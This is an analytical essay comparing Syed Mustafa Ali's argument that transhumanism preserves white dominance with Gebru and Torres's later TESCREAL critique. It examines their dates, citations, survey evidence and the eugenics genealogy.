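# Syed Mustafa Ali's critique of transhumanism and the later TESCREAL critique

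## The two critiques, their dates and who cites whom

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to enhance human beings beyond present human limits. Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, argued from 2017 that it helps preserve white dominance, and he soon applied the argument to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres began to use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, the first of which is transhumanism. In their account, these ideologies have roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and now drive the race to build human-level AI. Both critiques connect hopes for a technological future with the history of racism. Ali's came first, but whether that makes him a precursor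 of Gebru and Torres depends partly on what one means by "precursor".

### The three authors

Ali works in the Open University's School of Computing and Communications, but he published most of this work in journals of religion and philosophy. Before he turned to transhumanism, he wrote about race and the concept of information, and proposed a "decolonial computing" that would examine who builds computing systems and from what position in the world.

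Gebru became widely known at Google, where she co-led an AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute with management over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later.

Torres was a transhumanist and wrote about existential risk as a researcher in the field before becoming a critic of both. *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba's (2025) survey of speculation about AI, mentions Torres in both roles. It lists them under an earlier first name among the influential scholars of existential risk, next to Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and elsewhere cites Émile P. Torres as one of the field's critics, without noting that they are the same person. This background bears on the question of influence, because someone who had read the movement's literature as an insider had less need of an outside guide to it, though they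 could still have used one.

### Terms

Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, describes transhumanism as a philosophy that at its core "advocates the technological upgrading of the human species". Its adherents seek much longer lives, greater intelligence and greater well-being, though they differ in which they emphasize. Some look to genetic engineering and others to moving the mind into a computer. They also disagree about politics, where a libertarian wing stresses the individual's right to upgrade and a "techno-progressive" wing wants the benefits spread widely. Because the movement has no clear boundary, anyone who criticizes "transhumanists" has to choose whom to include. Ray Kurzweil, one of the largest influences on the movement, rejects the label, but Thomas counts as transhumanist anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement, whatever they call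 themselves.

In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024), Ali quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a "transhuman" as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman, and posthumans as possible future beings whose capacities so far exceed ours that they are no longer unambiguously human. Technological posthumanism is a related but distinct term for the expectation that such beings, made or remade by technology, will succeed humanity.

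Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a proposed AI system that can do any intellectual task at or above human level, but there is no agreed definition. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classified the competing definitions and concluded that they reflect incompatible values and assumptions.

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bostrom popularised the term in a 2002 essay. The second half of the definition is the more contentious because it requires a judgement about what humanity's future should contain. On Grba's reading of the essay, it should contain advanced technology and settlement beyond Earth. By that standard, a fair and sustainable civilisation that made no major technological progress would count as an existential failure, in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Bostrom's critics,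 including Torres, object to conclusions like this far more than to the idea of preventing extinction.

Decolonial theory is the study of how hierarchies made by European colonialism have persisted since colonial rule ended. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, Ali (2024) follows decolonial writers in using "coloniality" for the ways of ordering politics, economics, culture and knowledge that outlived the independence movements of the 1960s. He dates the system they belong to from Columbus's first voyage in 1492, but allows that its roots go back at least to the Crusades. He combines this approach with critical race theory, which treats racism more as something built into institutions than as individual prejudice.

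According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, the acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway growth in machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading remade minds through the universe), Rationalism (a largely online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence to find the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices).

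### What "precursor" can mean

In the loosest sense, a precursor is any earlier work. Historians of ideas often use the word more strictly, for a work that already made the claims a later work made famous, or for one that the later authors learned something from.

Who published first, who influenced whom and whether the critiques make the same claims are separate questions. Two people can reach the same conclusion without hearing of each other, and an author can take a great deal from a book and still reach the opposite view. Publication dates establish who came first, while reference lists provide only clues about influence. Only a direct comparison of the arguments can show whether Ali and the later critics made the same claims.

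### The timeline

Ali wrote *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* for a conference in Gothenburg, Sweden, and published it on 9 June 2017, three days before the conference opened. The paper is very short, close to a long abstract, with an introduction, a page or so on method, a "Summary of Argument" and two references, one to the literary theorist Neil Badmington and one to the media scholar Wendy Chun. Ali mostly says what he wants to argue, but he states in full his central claim that transhumanism is a technical and scientific response to a perceived threat to white supremacy. He made the fuller case in a fifteen-page chapter with the same title, in a book that Springer published in 2021.

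Ali's article closest to the later debate about AI came between the two. He first presented it at a symposium on AI and apocalypticism in Bedford, England, in April 2018, and published it in 2019 in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. In it he moved from transhumanism to existential risk, and suggested that warnings about AI as a threat to humanity may themselves serve to maintain white dominance. The Gothenburg paper does not discuss existential risk from AI, so his critique of that subject dates from 2018, or 2019 in print.

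The American rhetorician Dale Carrico criticized transhumanists over race before Ali did. He was writing blog posts about the whiteness of futurism by 2010, and in 2012 he titled a post with the question of whether transhumanism is racist. Ali cited these posts in 2019 and credited Carrico with taking race seriously, but objected that Carrico treated the modern world as capitalist first and racial second.

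In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, criticised what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach". Grba draws on their work to describe a cluster of three belief systems that support one another: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, wherever and whenever it occurs. The TESCREAL acronym also includes the first two. Cremer and Kemp therefore preceded Gebru and Torres more closely than Ali did, at least by date, in treating these ideologies as a cluster.

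Gebru attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety in *Wired* in November 2022. Torres followed in 2023 with a series for the news site Truthdig, "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". The series ended with *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which introduced TESCREAL to general readers as a strange word they might have seen in the past few months and mentioned that Gebru often used it on social media.

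Accounts of the coinage differ slightly. DAIR says that Gebru and Torres coined the term in 2023 in their joint paper. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, which introduces a public conversation between the two, dates the coinage to the period when Torres was curating the series. Both accounts can be true if the pair were drafting the paper while the series ran and used the word in public before the paper came out. The acronym was certainly in circulation in 2023, and the paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the people trying to build it.

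Ali's critique preceded Gebru and Torres's by about five or six years, depending on which texts one compares. His first short statement appeared about six years before they first used the acronym TESCREAL in public. His *Zygon* article appeared about five years before their *First Monday* paper, and this comparison is fairer because both texts are worked-out arguments. Even the Springer chapter, the latest of his three early texts, came out before the word TESCREAL existed.

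Ali published two more articles after the *First Monday* paper. *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* appeared in the journal *Religions* on 12 August 2024. It criticises a book by Roy Jackson, who had proposed an Islamic contribution to transhumanism, and it grew out of a talk Ali gave in Leeds in September 2022. Ali submitted the other article, on AI and political theology, to the journal *Philosophy and Society* on 6 May 2024, and the editors accepted it on 21 August.

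### What the reference lists contain

Ali's *Zygon* article cites none of Torres's early work on existential risk. Torres was still working within the field's literature at the time. The three entries in the article's reference list that contain the name "Torres" are by Nelson Maldonado-Torres, a decolonial philosopher. Ali does cite some transhumanist sources directly, including Bostrom's introduction to transhumanism, two pieces by the transhumanist James Hughes and a web page on existential risk from the Future of Life Institute.

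Ali names neither Gebru nor Torres in the reference lists of his two 2024 articles, although *First Monday* had published the TESCREAL paper in mid-April of that year. Timing only partly explains the omission. He submitted the *Philosophy and Society* article about three weeks after the TESCREAL paper came out, so he may well have finished the draft before he could have seen it. But he was still working on both lists well after the paper appeared. The editors accepted the *Philosophy and Society* article four months after the paper's publication, and Ali gives 19 August 2024 as the date on which he last checked its online sources. In the *Religions* article, he records visits to web sources on 30 April and 11 July.

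Ali also discusses Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022), a 2023 article by Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian on what they call "AI Empire", and David Golumbia's 2019 essay connecting belief in AGI with white supremacy. Someone reading this related work in the summer of 2024 could easily have come across the term TESCREAL, so it is perhaps a little surprising that Ali does not mention it, even in a footnote next to Golumbia.

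Subject matter is a better explanation for the *Religions* article, which criticizes a single book about Islam and naturally draws on Sufi and decolonial sources. It works less well for the article on political theology, which discusses both AGI and white supremacy. In both articles Ali says he is building on his own work of 2019, and for the argument about transhumanism he also refers the reader to the Springer chapter. This suggests that he was continuing his own earlier line of argument, with no visible debt to Gebru and Torres. The dates make a large debt unlikely anyway.

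Later writers often cite one critique but not the other. Grba cites Gebru's *Wired* article and an article by Torres on Bostrom and eugenics but not Ali, even though he uses Yarden Katz's *Artificial Whiteness* and a book by McQuillan, both of which Ali also discusses. Thomas does not cite Ali either, even though he cites a chapter by Christopher Coenen that is about seventy pages from "Transhumanism and/as Whiteness" in the same Springer volume.

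Thomas may have read Ali's chapter and found no use for it, or he may never have read it; we can't tell which from the list. Similarly, the lack of a citation to Gebru and Torres doesn't prove that Ali was unaware of their work. Authors leave out work they know because it appeared too late, because it belongs to another discipline, because they dislike it, or because they had to meet a word limit. The two critiques also reached readers by different routes. A scholar of religion might find Ali's critique in *Zygon*, while a technology researcher might find the TESCREAL critique in *First Monday* or on social media, and neither would have much reason to read the other's sources.

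A citation alone doesn't show how a writer used the source, so a count of references would treat Ali's citations of McQuillan and Katz alike. Ali cites McQuillan partly to disagree with him. McQuillan calls AI a supercharged bureaucracy and denies that it is an apocalyptic technology, while Ali wants to keep the idea of apocalypse. On this point, Ali seems to use McQuillan mainly for contrast. He builds on Katz, who argues that AI adapts to challenges as whiteness does, by making the stronger proposal that AI might itself be an adaptation of whiteness.

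In his acknowledgements, Thomas names Torres among the people who read and responded to his thesis, related articles or drafts of the book. This is better evidence of contact than most footnotes, but it does not show which ideas, if any, came from Torres.

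## Ali's argument that transhumanism preserves a racial hierarchy

Ali argues that European colonisers built the modern world order on a ranking of peoples in which "human" in practice meant "European". In his account, those ranked lower periodically challenge the ranking, white people become anxious about their position, and the ranking survives by taking a new form. He argues that transhumanism is the latest of these forms. His chapter in Hofkirchner and Kreowski's *Transhumanism* (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument, though his *Zygon* article, *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), is clearer on some of the steps.

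### The line of the human

Ali draws on the geographer Alastair Bonnett's idea that "white", "European" and "Christian" came to mean much the same thing in the colonies. He adds that the dominant group has changed its main name for itself over time, from Christian to European to white and, more recently, to Western. Under each name, its members tended to treat themselves as the standard for humanity. Decolonial writers call the resulting boundary the line of the human, with Europeans above it as fully human and colonised peoples below it as less than fully human.

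Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes both trace transhumanism to the Enlightenment and its confidence in reason and science. Ali accepts this history but uses it to criticise the movement. If Enlightenment humanism defined the human by contrast with the colonised, he argues, then a movement that extends humanism may extend that contrast too. He cites Badmington's warning that a posthumanism that announces the end of "Man" may instead be "extending 'his' term in office".

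An idea's origin doesn't settle what people later do with it. Anticolonial movements also appealed to a universal humanity, against the powers that had denied it to them. Ali makes a similar argument about computers in *Decolonising computing?* (2021), reasoning that computing is modern and modernity was founded on colonialism, so computing may still carry traces of colonialism. But that argument would apply equally to a payroll system and a plan to upload human minds, so he needs something more to explain what is special about transhumanism.

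### White Crisis

Ali uses the term "White Crisis" for a situation in which non-white people increasingly contest white dominance and white people respond with anxiety and a sense of threat. He finds it in a series of books about racial or Western decline. The American eugenicist Lothrop Stoddard published *The Rising Tide of Color: The Threat Against White World Supremacy* in 1920. Ronald Segal's *The Race War*, which Ali considers more ambivalent, appeared in 1966, and Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe: Immigration, Identity, Islam* appeared in 2017.

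Bonnett studied the British literature of this kind from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He found that writers worried most about the white race in the same period when they asserted its supremacy most openly, and he regards the two attitudes as aspects of the same thing. In his account, open talk of whiteness then gave way to talk of "the West", with the same predictions of doom. Bonnett's account is more complicated than Ali's, as Ali acknowledges in a note. Ali concentrates on the challenge from non-white people, whereas Bonnett includes the white masses at home as part of the perceived threat to white supremacy.

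Ali sees the election of Donald Trump, the Brexit vote and the rise of the far right as signs that White Crisis has returned. In his chapter for Hofkirchner and Kreowski, he relies on the sociologist Gurminder Bhambra, who argues that middle-class white voters decided both votes and were reacting to a narrowing gap between themselves and others. On this view, people can experience a White Crisis while they still have the advantage, because they are troubled by losing relative position.

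White Crisis describes the books on Ali's list reasonably well, but it is harder to apply to transhumanism, partly because the dates don't fit very well. In their preface, Hofkirchner and Kreowski place the movement's roots in the 1920s and 1930s and say it gained momentum over the last three decades. The first period fits Ali's account, since it is close to the date of Stoddard's book. The second begins around 1990, well after the anti-racist struggles of the 1960s and well before the votes of 2016. Ali could reply that the crisis never went away, and Bonnett does say that whiteness has a built-in tendency to crisis. But if there is always a crisis, the theory would fit equally well whenever transhumanism appeared.

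### Algorithmic racism

Ali calls the mechanism that connects these periods "algorithmic racism". He uses "algorithm" as a metaphor for a procedure repeated on new material, not to refer to biased software. Europeans justified the ranking first in religious terms, then in philosophical, scientific and, most recently, cultural ones. The same people might have been ranked low as heathens in one century, as an inferior biological race in another, and as a backward culture in a third. Ali thinks the newer justifications partly absorb the older ones, so an argument about culture can still contain religious hostility.

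Transhumanism supplies the next run of the procedure. The old ranking placed the human above the subhuman. As people once classed as subhuman win recognition as human, a new ranking appears with the transhuman above the human, and those who have just crossed the line find themselves in the lower group again. Ali quotes a compressed version of the idea from the scholar Monirul Islam: "today's subaltern is tomorrow's human or pre-posthuman". (A subaltern is someone at the bottom of a colonial order.)

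Ali borrowed the "and/as" in *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* from Wendy Chun, who had written about race "and/as" technology. Chun meant that it can be useful to substitute one term for the other, without claiming that they are identical. Ali likewise describes his proposal as a useful way of thinking about transhumanism.

Ali also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who provoked the new ranking. In the 2017 abstract he names "critical" posthumanists, who are mostly academic theorists attacking the idea of "Man". The 2021 abstract refers more broadly to challenges to Eurocentric humanism, and in 2024 he writes of challenges from non-European and non-white people. These are a much more plausible source of anxiety than the posthumanists, who seem unlikely to have led many engineers to take up life extension.

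Ali's argument still has a gap. The colonial ranking sorted people by ancestry, whereas the transhumanist one would sort them by how technology had changed them. The two rankings have the same structure, but the second preserves the first only if access to the technology follows ancestry, or if the people who decide what counts as an enhancement build racial standards into it. Ali's empirical evidence is mainly about who the transhumanists are.

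### The demographic evidence

Ali's main figures come from a survey he cites by its 2013 journal publication. Of the transhumanists who took part, 85.4% were white, 3.3% Asian and 1.0% black, and 10.0% reported multiple races. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) gives details of the survey that Ali leaves out. Hank Pellissier, a writer and manager at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, ran it online with the researcher Teresa Dal Santo from 10 to 18 July 2012. It drew 818 responses, so the 1.0% who were black were about eight people.

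The respondents were volunteers, and according to the IEET, all of them identified as transhumanists. Two transhumanists publicized the poll to their thousands of social media followers, and a transhumanist magazine featured it. The editor of KurzweilAI.net, a site about Kurzweil's ideas, declined to link to the poll, partly because of concerns about its methodology.

The survey is decent evidence that the movement's online networks were mostly white in 2012. It doesn't establish the racial make-up of transhumanists worldwide, because an English-language poll that spread through friends and followers would have missed many of those in Asia. Pellissier's summary also gives no countries of residence, so we can't tell how much whiter the respondents were than the people around them. In *My Favorite H+ Philosophers* (2012), Pellissier treated the same figures as a sign of narrow appeal, and blamed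 a culture with too much focus on gadgets and too little on feelings. He pointed out that 37.9% of respondents worked in mathematics, science or computing, and some of the racial imbalance may have come from those professions.

Ali's other figure comes from his own look at the website of Singularity University, a Californian education company co-founded by Kurzweil. On 24 May 2017, he found that 82% of its faculty speakers were "identifiable as white". This figure is in one way more relevant than a poll of followers, because it covers the people an organisation puts on stage. But Ali doesn't report how many speakers there were or how he identified their race, and he looked at only one institution on one day.

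He also cites a survey by Hughes in which only 35% of "technoprogressives", the movement's left wing, called themselves anti-racist. Whether that figure is low depends on how the survey asked the question. In an earlier survey, in 2013, the IEET let respondents choose several political labels from a long list. "Anti-racist" was the technoprogressives' second most popular individual label, chosen by 42%, behind "progressive" and ahead of "feminist" at 27%. Ali wonders what respondents to the later survey understood by racism.

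Even perfect figures on the race of transhumanists would not show whether the movement preserves white supremacy. A mountaineering club could be as white as Singularity University without doing so. Ali concedes in *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* that one might think the whiteness of transhumanists insufficient to determine the movement's orientation, but he answers that the historical pattern supplies the missing evidence. He also quotes Carrico's point that people can benefit from racist legacies while sincerely holding anti-racist beliefs. That is true, and it means that neither polls of transhumanists' opinions nor counts of how many are white can settle whether the movement preserves a racial hierarchy.

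Respondents' comments on the race question are perhaps the most revealing evidence. One asked, "aren't we beyond the importance of subspecies distinction?" Ali takes this as a sign that some transhumanists think of race only as biology, and so overlook it as a social arrangement that still favours some people over others. Only a handful of comments were published, but they do show the kind of oversight he describes.

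### The Muslim and the "Supermuslim"

In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, Ali applies the argument to Roy Jackson, who wanted to make transhumanism less Western. Jackson, who writes on Islam and the philosophy of religion, argued in a 2020 book that Muslims should help to shape the transhumanist future. He drafted principles for a future Muslim Transhumanist Association, one of which is to use technology to bring people closer to perfection, with the Prophet Muhammad as the model. Jackson thought that Muslims had contributed very little because they looked to the Qur'an and Islamic law for rulings. He wanted them to draw more on their poets, philosophers and mystics.

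Ali objects that under Jackson's proposal Muslims would have to give scripture and law a smaller role, while transhumanism could keep its goals unchanged. When Jackson writes that "we want Islam to be taken seriously", Ali asks who is supposed to take it seriously, if not the transhumanists. He calls the proposal assimilation. Since he regards transhumanism as a white project, he thinks Jackson is inviting Muslims to assimilate into whiteness, whether or not Jackson intends it.

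Much of the article is about religious ideas, and Ali's argument is stronger there. Jackson compares the transhuman with the Perfect Human of Sufism, the Islamic mystical tradition, as the poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal understood the figure. Ali replies that Sufis seek an inward transformation, and that their Perfect Human remains a finite being who never becomes God's equal. He thinks Jackson pushes such analogies too far, a possibility Jackson himself raises.

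A Muslim could accept this objection without holding any particular view of whiteness. The racial charge also assumes that transhumanism belongs to white people, and Jackson's book provides little evidence for that. Ali notes that Jackson barely mentions race, apart from one quotation from Bostrom about diversity. This is a real omission in a book about who gets to define the human, but leaving race out is different from promoting a racial hierarchy.

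Ali's test also has a problem. If Muslims stay away, transhumanism remains white, and if they join, he counts it as assimilation. He leaves room for Muslims to build their own technological futures outside the movement, but he doesn't describe a Muslim contribution from within that would count as changing transhumanism.

### Are non-white transhumanists a counterexample?

The same difficulty comes up with transhumanists in India, the subject of a 2018 book by the religion scholar Robert Geraci. Ali calls non-white advocates the exception that proves the rule, and suggests they are better understood as "regional dialects within a global language of white Transhumanism".

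The dialect metaphor is a good one, but it only partly supports Ali's argument. Dialects share a grammar, so one could check whether Indian transhumanists have goals of their own or only restate goals set in California in local terms. Ali doesn't make this comparison in the article. New speakers can also come to own a language as much as its original speakers do. English spread through the British Empire, but it would be odd to call an Indian novelist's English a white language today. Ali would need to explain why transhumanism can't change in the same way.

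Afrofuturist novelists such as Octavia Butler and Nnedi Okorafor write about characters whose bodies change radically, while keeping the history of oppression in the story. Ali could fairly say that these writers aren't transhumanists, but they show that one can imagine moving beyond present humanity without forgetting who was excluded from it in the past.

### What could count against the argument?

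In his chapter for Hofkirchner and Kreowski, Ali writes that transhumanism has many historical motives and that, under present conditions, White Crisis gives it a sense of urgency. Treating White Crisis as one cause among several is sensible, since few movements have a single cause, but it makes his claim much harder to test.

Researchers could test Ali's claim by asking whether transhumanists worry more about white decline than other people of the same age, education and profession. Historians could look for such worries in the early mailing lists. If neither group found anything, and if transhumanism grew just as fast in countries where white people were never dominant, even the modest version of his claim would be hard to defend. Ali offers no evidence of these kinds. He also treats transhumanism as a separate response to White Crisis, parallel to the "White Backlash" of the populist right.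 His theory therefore doesn't predict that technoprogressives would identify with the far right, so the IEET survey's finding that 0% of them did is weaker evidence against it.

The qualification also gets weaker over time. In the conclusion of *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, Ali says that transhumanism should be understood as a project "aimed at" maintaining and refining white supremacist hegemony. This is a much stronger claim than saying that transhumanism is influenced by an anxiety or has the effect of preserving an inequality. The evidence in his earlier work doesn't support it, and the article on Jackson adds little further evidence.

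No transhumanist seems to have published a direct reply to Ali. The closest is "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", an essay by Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh that responds to the later critique. They object that critics treat different futurist philosophies as one reactionary bundle and blame a Silicon Valley elite for promoting it. They want the left to have its own futurism. They argued against the acronym again in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

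The charge of conspiracy thinking mostly doesn't apply to Ali, because he describes a social structure and his argument doesn't require a plot. The charge fits better when he uses words like "aimed at". He had already rejected a similar charge in a note to the *Zygon* article, where he insisted, against Hughes, that talk of "race war" was historical analysis and not a conspiracy theory. Hughes and Sennesh's complaint about bundling is a bigger problem for him. The IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* distances the technoprogressives from libertarians such as Peter Thiel and Peter Diamandis, who expect superhuman technology to make inequality irrelevant. Diamandis is the other co-founder of Singularity University, so Ali took his count of speakers from the wing of the movement that Hughes's side criticises. But the two wings are far from completely separate, since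 63% of the technoprogressives in the IEET survey supported singularitarianism.

Hughes's side also has a practical answer to Ali, which is to give everyone access to enhancement. Pellissier reported that 60.7% of respondents to the 2012 poll said ending social inequality interested them "very much". If people of every ancestry could become transhuman on equal terms, the division between transhumans and other humans would no longer follow the racial one, and Ali's final premise would fail.

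Ali doesn't accept this. He wrote in 2019 that his reading applies to the progressive version of the movement as much as to the libertarian one. In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* he makes two points about Bostrom's call for "wide access" to technology: wide access need not be equitable, and it leaves open whether people should want the technology at all. The first point is correct, but it is an argument for fairer distribution, which technoprogressives already favour. The second is more fundamental. Jackson expects that the few who refuse to become posthuman will be "effectively signing their death warrant". In such a world, someone who declined enhancement for religious reasons would be worse off however fairly society had offered it. Ali has good reason to object to that hierarchy, but it would be racial only if refusal followed racial lines.

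## Gebru and Torres's argument from eugenics, compared with Ali's

Gebru and Torres also argue that transhumanism carries on an old hierarchy, but they mean the one eugenicists drew up in Britain and the United States about a century ago. They group transhumanism with six other ideologies and trace the group back to eugenics and forward to the companies trying to build AGI.

### The seven ideologies and the case for bundling them

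Most of the dates in the table come from Globaia's digest of the *First Monday* paper. Globaia is a group that makes science visualisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appears twice in the table, is a self-taught AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the view that AGI would probably kill everyone.

| Ideology | What its adherents hold | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | The biologist Julian Huxley spread the word in 1957; an organised movement followed in the late 1980s |
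| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, best of all under free markets | Max More and Tom Morrow's Extropy Institute, from 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast to comprehend | Kurzweil's books and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) |
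| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can | William MacAskill and Toby Ord's circle in Oxford, around 2011 |
| Longtermism | Most people who will ever live may live in the far future, so their interests should weigh heavily now | Also Oxford; the name dates from 2017 |

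In the public conversation that Truthdig hosted, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience because the paper had become unmanageable without one. Bostrom, for example, had ties to several of the movements it covers. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity and was close to Goertzel. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he helped found longtermism.

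Gebru and Torres give four further reasons for grouping the ideologies together. The ideologies have a common ancestry and overlapping memberships, they combine a promise of utopia with a warning of doom, their communities share discriminatory attitudes, and they have great influence among technology billionaires.

The overlap is easy to show for the first half of the acronym. Torres, in the Truthdig article on the acronym, treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so four of the seven ideologies are transhumanist. The other three are harder to fit in. Gebru said in the public conversation that they don't have to be transhumanist, and identified the common thread as a utilitarian habit of maximising some value. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, makes the stronger claim that the movement's leaders and funders use the movement to make transhumanism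 look like a natural extension of foreign aid. That would connect the two halves of the acronym, but only for the leaders and funders, not for the many people who joined to buy malaria nets.

In the same article, Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" both as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". These definitions would produce very different lists of people. Torres's examples under the looser definition include Bostrom, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius asked Torres whether a lot of people buy into the whole bundle. The support for singularitarianism that the IEET found among technoprogressives suggests some overlap, but far from a complete one.

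### From Galton to the AGI companies

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres distinguishes positive eugenics, which encouraged people with "desirable" traits to have more children, from negative eugenics, which tried to stop other people from having any. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, according to The British Academy. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and the 1970s, and the Nazis studied its programme. Gebru and Torres call all this first-wave eugenics. It acted on whole populations over generations by changing who had children.

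The first wave of eugenics also continued after the Nazis. In Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, Torres points out that Sweden kept sterilising people until 1975 and Japan passed its eugenic law in 1948 and repealed it only in 1996.

Julian Huxley connects the first wave of eugenics to transhumanism. He was the first director of UNESCO, and Bernhardt-Radu (2024), in *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, examines why he thought eugenics was the key to a more harmonious world. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, says he personifies the conjunction of eugenics, genetics and the modern synthesis, which joined genetics to Darwin's theory. In 1957 Huxley wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and called this belief transhumanism. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. This is the strongest connection in the argument,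 because Huxley promoted both causes at about the same time.

Huxley fits less well into a history of racism. Torres acknowledges that Huxley, after seeing the rise of Nazism in the 1930s, came to believe that eugenicists should reject racism. His example is therefore rather poor evidence that transhumanism came out of white supremacy, though it is good evidence that it came out of eugenics.

The paper dates second-wave eugenics to the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation. This would not require controlling a population's breeding, because parents could choose their children's traits and adults might one day alter themselves. Torres treats transhumanism as the leading example of a version based on individual choice. Philosophers already called this version "liberal eugenics", so the word "eugenics" is not just an insult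 that the critics made up.

The history is thinner for the next step, from Huxley to the Extropians of the late 1980s and 1990s. Torres shows that the Extropians had Huxley's word and much of his ambition, but doesn't trace how they got either from him. The later connections are through individual people. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were all active Extropians in the 1990s, and Goertzel later popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and co-wrote the first book on it. Gebru said she hadn't expected such a direct link to eugenics before she read Goertzel's work and saw that he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans.

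DeepMind's early investors included Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two institutes that study existential risk. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk, Altman and Thiel helped start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which by 2023 had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from funders whom Gebru places in the TESCREAL bundle, above all the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried.

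This evidence shows that believers helped start the companies, but not that their beliefs drive the race today. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and Gebru and Torres accept in their paper that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. Their argument is most convincing for the early years. Gebru remembers that about a decade earlier, the people who talked this way were on the fringe and many researchers laughed at them. Anyone who funded AGI then probably had a reason besides expected revenue. Once the products were selling, investors could fund it for profit.

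### The evidence that old attitudes persist

Transhumanists say they have broken with the old eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, rejects both its coercion and its assumptions about race and class. In *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres argues that the prejudices survived in transhumanism.

The article starts with an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while explaining how others might hear the claim. After Torres found the email and asked people about it, Bostrom published an apology. He called his use of the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Torres takes this as a refusal to retract the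 claim. Some members of the list had objected to Bostrom's email at the time. According to Globaia's digest, others worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-eugenicists.

Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risk matters more to the argument because it helped found the field. It lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers ("dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic"). Bostrom wrote that if people with less intellectual talent went on having more children, humanity might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species". He said that intellectual achievement and fertility were negatively correlated "in some places". Torres suspects a racial meaning in that phrase, because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time.

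Torres leaves out the part where Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores had been rising for a century, that natural evolution is too slow to have much effect before other developments make the question irrelevant, and that he expected genetic engineering to let parents choose genes linked to intelligence. The passage is therefore weak evidence that he was alarmed about who was having children, but better evidence for the genealogy, since he takes up a worry of first-wave eugenics and mentions a remedy from the second wave.

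He returned to the subject in a 2017 chapter, in which he and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. Torres looked up the three papers they cited, all from the 1970s and 1980s, and found that one compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite people. That citation is stronger evidence than the phrase "in some places", though citing a paper for one finding doesn't mean endorsing the rest of it.

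Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people. A candidate lost points for an IQ below 120 or for working on global poverty, and gained them for working on AI safety. Cremer described a trial, not a policy, but her account suggests that the interest in IQ went beyond online boasting. Torres also found that Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu had taken figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, whom many critics regard as a scientific racist.

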